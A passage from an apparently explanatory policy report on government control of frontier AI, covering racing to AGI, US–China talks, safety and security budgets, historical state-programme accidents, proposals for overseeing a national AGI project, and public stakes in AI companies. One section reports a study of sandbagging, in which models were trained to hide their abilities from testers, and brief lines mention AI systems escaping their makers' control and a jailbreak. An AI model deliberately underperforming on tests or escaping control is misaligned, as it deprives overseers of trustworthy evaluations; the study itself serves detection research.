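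In the last row, a country neither gains nor loses by racing against a cautious rival, and it still does better to race if the rival does. A nervous government would not hold back because of these numbers alone. The case against racing also needs the claim that one country's decision affects the other's, so that racing may provoke a rival that would otherwise have been cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this claim when they discuss the fourth premise.

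Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, examine a US national project in more detail. They list seven ways it could fail:

- China overtakes it.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- It leads to war.
- Hardware or software limits stop its progress.
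- The developers fail to align their systems.
- The resulting AI brings no decisive advantage, for example because other countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
- Its leaders abuse their power or can't agree to use it.

The project would have to avoid all seven to achieve its aims. Barnett and Scher also compare it with three alternatives:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
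|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who already favour a halt, and they assume that governments manage to put one in place, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. Comparing the first two rows is more useful for judging government involvement. A national project would keep dangerous models away from criminals better than private companies would, but it would make war more likely and would not reduce the risk of losing control. Barnett and Scher expect the United States to pursue such a project anyway.

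### Could a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees with the critics about speed. In her chapter of the Perry World House collection, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when nobody knows how far rivals have got. Progress in AI is hidden in code and data, and governments that can't see it tend to assume the worst. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other.

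Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars once it exists. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, a government could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move. If rivals had similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other. She assumes governments would know roughly how advanced each other's systems were, from published test results, the size of training runs and electricity use.

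Her own historical example raises a difficulty. She says the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 because each was unsure of the other. But these crises all came after the first atomic bomb, so the bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty. AGI might not end it either, since a government could know that its rival had AGI and still have little idea what the rival could do with it.

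Competition also tends to make developers more secretive, and Kreps accepts that a country could end up at a disadvantage if it opened up and its rival did not. Her argument therefore gives little support to a new Manhattan Project, which would provide speed without openness. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as an AI policy driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others, so China can compete hard in AI without racing. They cite a 2025 study by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign of an AGI race in China's public statements, investment or concentration of resources.

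Much of what the Chinese government has done since then fits his finding. The AI Plus initiative and the new five-year plan both aim for wide adoption. Officials also reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei chips, although a government racing to AGI would have wanted its best laboratory to use the best chips available. Even the Commission's report introduces AI as one of several industries, along with batteries, aviation and robotics, in which China wants self-sufficiency and global dominance, which fits an industrial policy better than a crash programme.

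There is also some evidence that China may be racing to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's main objective. State funds could help such companies, and officials are reportedly worried about researchers giving away secrets. In September 2026 Xi Jinping, like Trump, rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. This refusal doesn't show that China is racing, but it does little to reassure worried American officials. China could also have a secret programme, although a large one would be hard to hide.

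The Chinese state seems to care most about wide adoption of AI and independence from foreign suppliers, while China's private laboratories pursue AGI with its approval. In 2026, US officials Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton made clearer statements about being first than Chinese officials did. Chinese officials say less in public, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

China's aims could change quickly. South Korea began planning a much larger frontier programme within months of Mythos, and the chips and data centres that China is building for ordinary users would also be useful in a race. An American project openly aimed at beating China would give Beijing a strong reason to change course. Barnett and Scher expect that China would respond by either entering an arms race or threatening sabotage.

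### Are governments better treaty partners than companies?

If governments ran frontier development, they might find it easier to agree on limits. A national project that absorbed several companies would leave fewer developers to persuade. Barnett and Scher, who oppose such a project, accept that it could make a later halt simpler. A government can also promise that everyone in its territory will obey a treaty, which no company can do on behalf of its competitors.

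Governments are also better at checking each other, because they have satellites and intelligence agencies and can let foreign inspectors into their sites. Katzke and Futerman add other methods, such as independent auditors, protection for whistleblowers and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the agreement, so no foreign official would see the code.

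But state ownership also makes inspection harder. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because it is hard to design inspections that prove compliance without exposing military secrets. An inspector at a company's data centre might see trade secrets, but if a national project trained its models on the same machines that ran military systems, the inspector might also learn about war plans or weapons. Katzke and Futerman propose keeping the two kinds of work in separate buildings, but that helps only if the other side believes the separation is real.

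In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian versions are often identical and both are used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception, since a project to build it would need data centres too large to mistake for ordinary ones. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because companies are building enormous data centres for commercial models, and a satellite photograph doesn't show which kind of model a developer is training.

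Vaynman and Volpe propose a smaller agreement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies would join to keep their access to government contracts and profitable markets. The plan depends on private developers having their own commercial interests, so a full government takeover could make it harder to carry out.

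National pride is another obstacle. A leader who has presented a national model as proof of the country's standing will be embarrassed to abandon it. Aschenbrenner's offer would require many governments to abandon their models in exchange for a promised share of American AI. The American ban on foreign access to Fable 5 gave even allies a good reason to doubt such a promise.

Most of a government's advantages in making treaties come from its authority over companies, which it can have without owning their laboratories. But the added secrecy and the fear of military defeat come mostly from having a national project. A government that wants an agreement may therefore do better to regulate private developers than to replace them.

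### The US–China talks of September 2026

The United States and China reached their most recent agreement on AI when neither had a known national frontier project. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel and to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks planned for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

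China's account emphasised joint efforts to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Preventing misuse is an easier subject than the race itself, because both governments want to keep dangerous models from criminals and neither has to slow down to do so. The channel, described as a safety measure in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), could still be useful in a crisis. If an important training run failed or an AI system began attacking networks abroad, the government responsible could tell the other that it was an accident. The other government might not believe this, but without a channel it would have to guess what had happened.

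### Could states share safety methods and keep the rest secret?

An online essay, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, proposes that governments publish their alignment methods, including the code, training procedures and tests, while keeping secret what makes their models powerful. A country could do this by itself. Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. If they classify it, China continues with worse methods and may lose control of a system that harms Americans too. Publishing it would make both countries safer, and the United States would still have the more capable models.

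The essay underestimates the downside of sharing alignment methods. It argues that there is almost none, because these methods only protect against loss of control and don't help to win wars. But commanders want weapons that do what they intend, so a method that makes an AI system more obedient also makes it a better weapon. Some methods make models both more capable and better behaved, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The essay acknowledges this overlap and suggests leaving out the details that would help most with capability, though other researchers might then be unable to reproduce the method. It also predicts that security agencies will refuse to share unless legislators force them, and calls for an independent body to decide what counts as alignment.

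Sharing safety research could also speed up a race, since moderate rivals may take more risks once a technology seems safer. This is a reason to share tests that reveal dangerous behaviour before techniques that reduce it. A government that discovers a serious fault in its own model has a new reason to slow down, even if the test came from a rival.

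## Would governments invest more in safety than companies do?

A government has better reasons than a company to pay for AI safety, because it has to deal with the harm when something goes wrong. Government budgets in 2026 only partly reflect this. Britain and the United States both pay public researchers to test frontier models, but the sums are tiny compared with what the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomous weapons. Much of the new money is for stopping hackers, terrorists and foreign spies, and less is for alignment.

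### Why a state might spend more

If a terrorist used an AI model to start an epidemic, the company that built the model might go bankrupt, but the government would have to treat the sick, keep hospitals open and face the voters. The government therefore has more reason than the company to be careful, as in the game theory models.

A government has no quarterly revenue to protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could reduce the risks if it took over AGI development, but does not recommend that it do so. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing, and no American competitor would gain by ignoring it, though foreign competitors still could.

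Governments are also better at protecting models from other governments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. A company can encrypt its files and check its employees' references, but it can't run a counter-intelligence service, read secret files on job applicants or threaten to retaliate against the state responsible for a theft.

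### Why it might spend less, or spend badly

Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for companies, which can pay far more than a civil service. Britain has partly overcome this problem. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had more trouble. It tested GPT-5.6 before its public release and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing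 its research, so outside experts could not check its findings. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians soften the results, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

Secrecy can hide faults even when nobody intends it to. Millions of people use a commercial chatbot, and some will find its mistakes and complain in public. If only a few hundred officials with security clearances use a model, they will find fewer mistakes, and it may be a crime to tell anyone else about them.

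Politicians have deadlines too. A minister may rush out a model to have something to show before an election or a summit, just as a company may rush to beat a competitor's launch. Elections can also interrupt safety work. In July 2026 Britain's new government under Andy Burnham decided to abolish the department that contained the AI Security Institute, Computer Weekly reported. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". The institute survived and received more money that autumn.

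### What governments spend

The institute gets £66 million (about $88 million) a year and has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not describe this as a yearly sum, so it can't simply be added to the £66 million.

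CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from CAISI's parent agency, lists $11 million for 2026 and a request for $28 million for 2027. In June, a US House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

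The clearest example of public money for alignment is the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British institute runs. It had raised more than £27 million by early 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so the money is only partly public.

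Military budgets are much larger. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. A Pentagon official said the $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026), so it would pay for aircraft and supply systems as well as software. The Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, all of it through reconciliation, according to the military news site Defence Blog.

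| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million ($88 million) a year | Testing and research on misuse, alignment, control and social effects |
| Extra money for the institute | £120 million ($160 million) | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million ($36 million) in total | Alignment research, with public and company money |
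| CAISSI | $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Testing of commercial and Chinese models, and promotion of American AI |
| Pentagon autonomous warfare group | $225.9 million in 2026; $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | Autonomy, drones and logistics |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | Nothing in 2026; $4.2 billion requested for 2027 | The military's own AI infrastructure |

The 2027 request for autonomous warfare is almost 2,000 times the request for CAISI. This ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, since a drone fleet costs more than a team of researchers however much a government values safety. The safety figure also leaves out the Pentagon's testing of its own weapons and the National Security Agency's secret testing of models for hacking ability. Even so, 1 per cent of the autonomous warfare request would pay for the British institute for six years.

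Companies publish test results and safety policies but seldom say how much they spend on safety, so a proper comparison with governments isn't possible. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but providing credits costs a company less than their face value.

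Safety spending at a company is hard to define because some safety work, such as training a model not to mislead its users, also makes the model easier to sell. A developer that spent $10 billion a year and put 2 per cent of it into safety would spend more than twice the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. Governments may therefore spend less on safety than companies do, even if they care more about it.

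### Is the money for security or for alignment?

"Safety" covers several kinds of work. If a model can design a dangerous virus, security measures stop a foreign spy from copying it, safeguards against misuse make it refuse a terrorist's request, and access controls limit it to approved laboratories. Alignment research is meant to keep the model from doing something dangerous that none of its users wanted.

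The American restrictions of 2026 were almost entirely about the first three. The June order set up tests of hacking ability, officials took only days to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak and foreign access, and they slowed the release of GPT-5.6 because of its cyber skills. When reports appeared of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump left that risk to the companies, asking them in September for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary White House accord. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

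The plans for CAISSI have a similar emphasis. Gates and Szakal list cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress as subjects for its testing and research. They don't mention alignment. The first purpose they give for the extra money is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen the country's "technological and marketplace dominance".

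Britain also talks about security more than safety. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The October 2026 package, worth about £600 million according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Together these are about two and a half times the institute's £120 million.

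But alignment research continued under the new name. The institute lists alignment and control among its research areas, and in June 2026 a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that alignment was something "we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. So a government can fund alignment research if officials accept it as part of national security.

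There is also evidence that states do not readily pay for security. The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main US civilian cyberdefence body, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The cut is 25 times the request for CAISSI. Congress can change the proposal, but it suggests that the administration values military strength and control over AI models more than defensive security in general.

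Officials probably find spending on security easier to justify than spending on alignment. A cyberattack has a culprit and measurable results, and an agency is responsible for stopping it. An alignment failure may involve no foreign enemy, and research to prevent such a failure could take longer than a minister's time in office.

Security and alignment overlap, however, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows. In this study, Taylor, Black and colleagues, including researchers from the British institute, examined whether testers could catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Testers who looked only at the answers failed because the models imitated a weaker model well. Looking at the models'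 internal activity seemed more promising, but other unusual behaviour could mislead the testers.

Extra training worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to make every sandbagging model perform at its full ability. But some honest models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The researchers had also made the models sandbag on purpose, and a model that learned to do so by itself might behave differently. Sandbagging still matters for the American tests, because a model that hid its hacking skills could fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model. A government that pays only for security tests may therefore be unable to trust the results.

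### The safety record of state programmes

States have not run frontier AI projects long enough to have a safety record with them, but they have run other dangerous programmes. In several of the worst accidents in those programmes, managers kept to a schedule despite a known risk or hid the danger from people who might have objected.

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. NASA had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not pull it open against the pressure. Managers had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. Schedule pressure and prestige both contributed, as NASA and its contractor were hurrying to land on the Moon before the end of the decade, a deadline President Kennedy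 had set for reasons of prestige. Secrecy had a smaller role, although Congress learned only after the fire that a 1965 NASA review had strongly criticised the contractor's work.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's ambitious flight schedule had put pressure on the whole programme.

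Engineers' objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger never reached the most senior launch officials, although official secrecy did not cause the accident. Prestige may have added to the pressure, since NASA wanted to show that spaceflight was routine and had a schoolteacher on board. The commission that investigated the accident, however, found no outside pressure to launch that day. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that managers gradually came to see O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. AI developers could make the same mistake if a model misbehaved repeatedly without causing serious harm.

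At Hanford, in Washington State, the US government made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and then for much of the Cold War arsenal. In the early years, the plant's operators processed used reactor fuel before most of its radioactive iodine had decayed. The iodine drifted over farmland and reached people mainly through milk. The wartime schedule explains much of this early pollution, and prestige mattered little. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released a large amount of iodine in an experiment to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. Because of secrecy, residents could not protect themselves or complain. Most learned what had happened only in 1986, when the government made thousands of pages of records public. A later federal study found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the plant also left about 56 million gallons of waste in underground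 tanks, and some of the tanks have leaked.

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the 1970s as an apparently civilian drug organisation, and used it to develop biological weapons that it had promised by treaty to give up. In 1988 a researcher at one of its laboratories, Nikolai Ustinov, died after accidentally infecting himself with the Marburg virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that Ustinov's colleagues then developed the strain from his body into a weapon. In the wider weapons programme's deadliest known accident, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

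Secrecy was the biggest problem in the Soviet programme, because no outside inspector could visit laboratories that officially did not do this work. Production pressure may also have contributed to the accident at Sverdlovsk. According to Alibek, one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without it. Prestige can't have been a motive, because the government denied that the programme existed.

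The US Navy's reactor programme is the best counterexample. It was secret, competed with the Soviet Union and brought the Navy great prestige, but the Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, though not because of damage to a reactor core. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme from the late 1940s until 1982, interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and had his own inspectors in the shipyards. He also held a post at the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so naval commanders in a hurry could not easily overrule him.

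The Soviet navy faced the same rivalry and at least as much secrecy, but had a far worse safety record. In 1961 a reactor on the hurriedly built submarine K-19 lost its cooling at sea, and eight sailors died of radiation sickness within weeks. The comparison suggests that military competition and secrecy don't make accidents inevitable if someone has the authority and time to insist on safety.

NASA improved safety after the Apollo 1 fire. It flew no astronauts for 20 months while engineers redesigned the hatch and replaced flammable materials, and it still reached the Moon in 1969. The public knew about the fire and Congress was asking questions. Such scrutiny would be less likely after an accident in a classified AI project.

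These cases can't show that governments are more careless than companies. They are famous because they went wrong, and private industry has equivalents. Boeing, for example, hurried its 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### What a safer government project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from some of the better safety systems in government and industry. The abstract of her paper promises four priorities for a centralised AGI project, but she sets out only three:

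- The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether researchers are likely to solve it in time.
- Its leaders should stay free to give up the race if the evidence suggests that they can't build AGI safely.
- They should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence and without provoking an attack.

She then proposes seven safety features. Some need only good management, while others require Congress or the president to give up some control.

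| Feature | How it would work | Political decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Staff report at set intervals, after large increases in computing power and when a model shows a listed ability | Congress strengthens protection for whistleblowers |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run; longer pauses need approval from more senior people | The president and project leaders accept delays |
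| Oversight board | Civilian experts approve or block major training runs and internal uses of a model | Congress gives the board binding powers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | The government appoints a special inspector general, if it chooses that model |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the developers track rivals and plan for crises | The president is willing to negotiate |
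| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | The government funds it and works with other countries |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up research | Leaders accept slower progress |

The reporting system would draw on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their managers could also take a complaint to a panel that would have to resolve it, as they can at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To keep their names secret, they could have someone else present the complaint.

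The pause rules resemble those in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power in an AI project, so she would require a senior person's approval for any pause longer than about an hour. She also wants the project to stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins or before staff start using a new model. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. The team could go ahead only if more than a simple majority of the board agreed.

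The board depends on Congress more than the other features do. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations that the Energy Department must answer but can reject. She wants the AI board to have veto power. She would limit it to technical safety and leave strategy to elected leaders, although she accepts that the two are hard to separate when a rival is close behind.

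Hastings-Woodhouse's geopolitics division is meant to keep the project from racing against an imaginary competitor. Developers who want more money and fewer restrictions have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, so the division would assess it instead. If the project paused because of a serious danger, she thinks the United States should tell China, if possible provide evidence that China could check, and seek a treaty. That would be difficult for a president who had started the project to beat China.

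The limits on automated research would be just as unpopular with anyone trying to develop AI quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI systems made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up. She therefore wants a firm limit on how much AI may speed up development.

American policy in 2026 shows little sign of this kind of political will. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements to speed up the use of AI, nearly the opposite of a board that can stop a project. Hastings-Woodhouse names the centre now called CAISSI as an obvious source of experts for the oversight board, but the centre has struggled to keep a director.

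The greatest obstacle is that her rules would probably slow the project down. She doubts that researchers can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that adopted all seven features would have to accept the likelihood of pauses before it began. The verification project requires the least sacrifice, because its researchers could work outside the secret programme and with other countries. She cites an estimate that about 18 months of concentrated work could produce good prototypes of chips that enforce agreed limits on AI development.

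## What happens to oversight when a government owns or directs AI development?

The oversight board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could stop a dangerous training run only if the government in charge of the project obeyed it. Officials who inspect a private company can fine it or take it to court, and they lose little if it fails. But once the government makes money from the company, needs it for defence or has told voters that its AI leads the world, a serious fault is bad news for the inspectors' own employer.

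### Regulators with something to lose

For two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear reactors and regulated their safety. Critics said it was too lenient towards the industry it was trying to build up. In 1974, Congress split the commission and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department office that tests frontier models now has a similar dual role, since it also promotes American AI.

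A regulator can become lenient without owning the companies it oversees. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later headed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers.

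Revenue also gives a government a reason to relax its oversight. Export controls on advanced chips exist to protect national security, but Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. On $1 billion of sales, the government earns $150 million if it grants the licence and nothing if it refuses.

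Oversight also becomes harder when soldiers rely on a model every day, because an official who finds a fault in it has to either leave the fault in place or take the model away from them. Even when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he allowed six months for the change.

### Who would vote the public's shares?

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Trump administration that the government take a stake in AI companies. The idea attracted wide attention in June 2026, when Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Days later, Trump said that making Americans partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

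In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government stake would give officials a "vested interest" in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. Officials were then deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely. One investor called the offer a political move to win favour, and *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggested that the companies might be seeking insurance against regulation.

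Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would use a one-time tax to take half the stock of any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI computing or advanced robotics. That would include many firms that don't build frontier models. Seven commissioners, one of them an expert in AI safety, would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator said Americans needed "the ability to slow it down".

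The U.S. government already holds stakes in other industries. In August 2025 it converted subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9 per cent stake in the company. At U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions but no claim on profits.

| | Public share | Who votes | Effect on a decision to slow a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 per cent | The government, which agreed to side with Intel's board on most matters | Almost no power over management, and a gain if the company grows |
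| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 per cent | Not settled in the reported terms | Few votes, but officials who regulate releases would lose money from a delay |
| Sanders bill | 50 per cent | Seven commissioners | Enough votes to obstruct management, but a larger loss from a delay |
| Golden share, if applied to AI | No claim on profits | The president or someone the president chooses | A possible veto over releases, with no financial loss from using it |

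Shareholders normally vote on directors, not products, and the directors appoint the managers who decide when to release a model. A 5 per cent stake would therefore add little to the government's existing power as a regulator, and would mostly affect how willing it was to use that power.

Public ownership would do little to discourage a short delay but much more to discourage the long pauses that some safety researchers want. Suppose that holding back one model cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, or $17 billion. A government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $850 million, which is small next to the federal budget. The Sanders fund would lose $8.5 billion, but because it would pay out only 5 per cent of its value each year, the yearly payment to each American would fall by little more than a dollar. If a long, industry-wide pause cut the fund's value by a fifth, however, a $1,000 payment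 would fall by $200, and voters would notice.

Owning shares in every company could also make coordination easier. A fund with half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic gains nothing when one merely takes customers from the other, so it has less reason than either company to want them to race. A government with shares in OpenAI alone would have reason to favour it over its competitors.

But the commissioners' influence might fade. Unless the companies paid large dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in a decade.

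David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's "AI czar" but still advised the White House, opposed public stakes in AI companies because he feared "corporate-government fusion". According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Sacks warned that a government with its own AI could rewrite history, spy on citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He expected conservatives to be among the victims. The danger he described comes from government control, which doesn't require owning shares. A week later the government forced two Anthropic models off the market without owning any of the company, and Sacks took the government's side.

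No frontier developer is publicly known to have given the government shares by December 2026. The talks with OpenAI were still preliminary in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The cases for and against public ownership

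*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the public should own AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work. It also argues that taxpayers may have to rescue the industry and should get the companies in return. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and calls a government stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies.

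Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that the founders of both feared what profit-seeking companies would do with AI but then gave in to the same market pressures, and that a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on Schneier's website, warns that partial ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hurt the companies' value. These positions are compatible because a full owner can choose to give up profit, while a government with a 5 per cent stake has the same interest in a high share price as other investors and cannot change the company's purpose.

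Public ownership doesn't guarantee public control. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry and argues that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake in its future.

Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and partial government stakes. He expects officials to pick favourites, companies to spend their effort on pleasing politicians, and the United States to give up the competition among firms that made it strong in technology. The administration has already used its golden share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he fears that officials would put similar pressure on AI companies over their models' output. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

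Thierer's evidence is strongest on innovation and free speech. It is less relevant to accidents that harm outsiders, because competition gives companies too little reason to prevent them. His alternative also depends on Congress passing rules. Norway's oil industry suggests that a state can be both owner and regulator if different officials do the two jobs. The state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, while a separate agency regulates offshore safety.

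### Control without ownership

The researchers who described soft nationalisation in 2024 thought a full takeover of AI companies was unlikely. Google and other owners of leading laboratories were worth more than $1 trillion each, their laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers believed competition kept the country ahead. The researchers thought officials could meet most of their security needs more cheaply by using one "policy lever" after another as their worries grew. They listed 13 groups of levers, most ranging from mild to severe. The table shows six of them.

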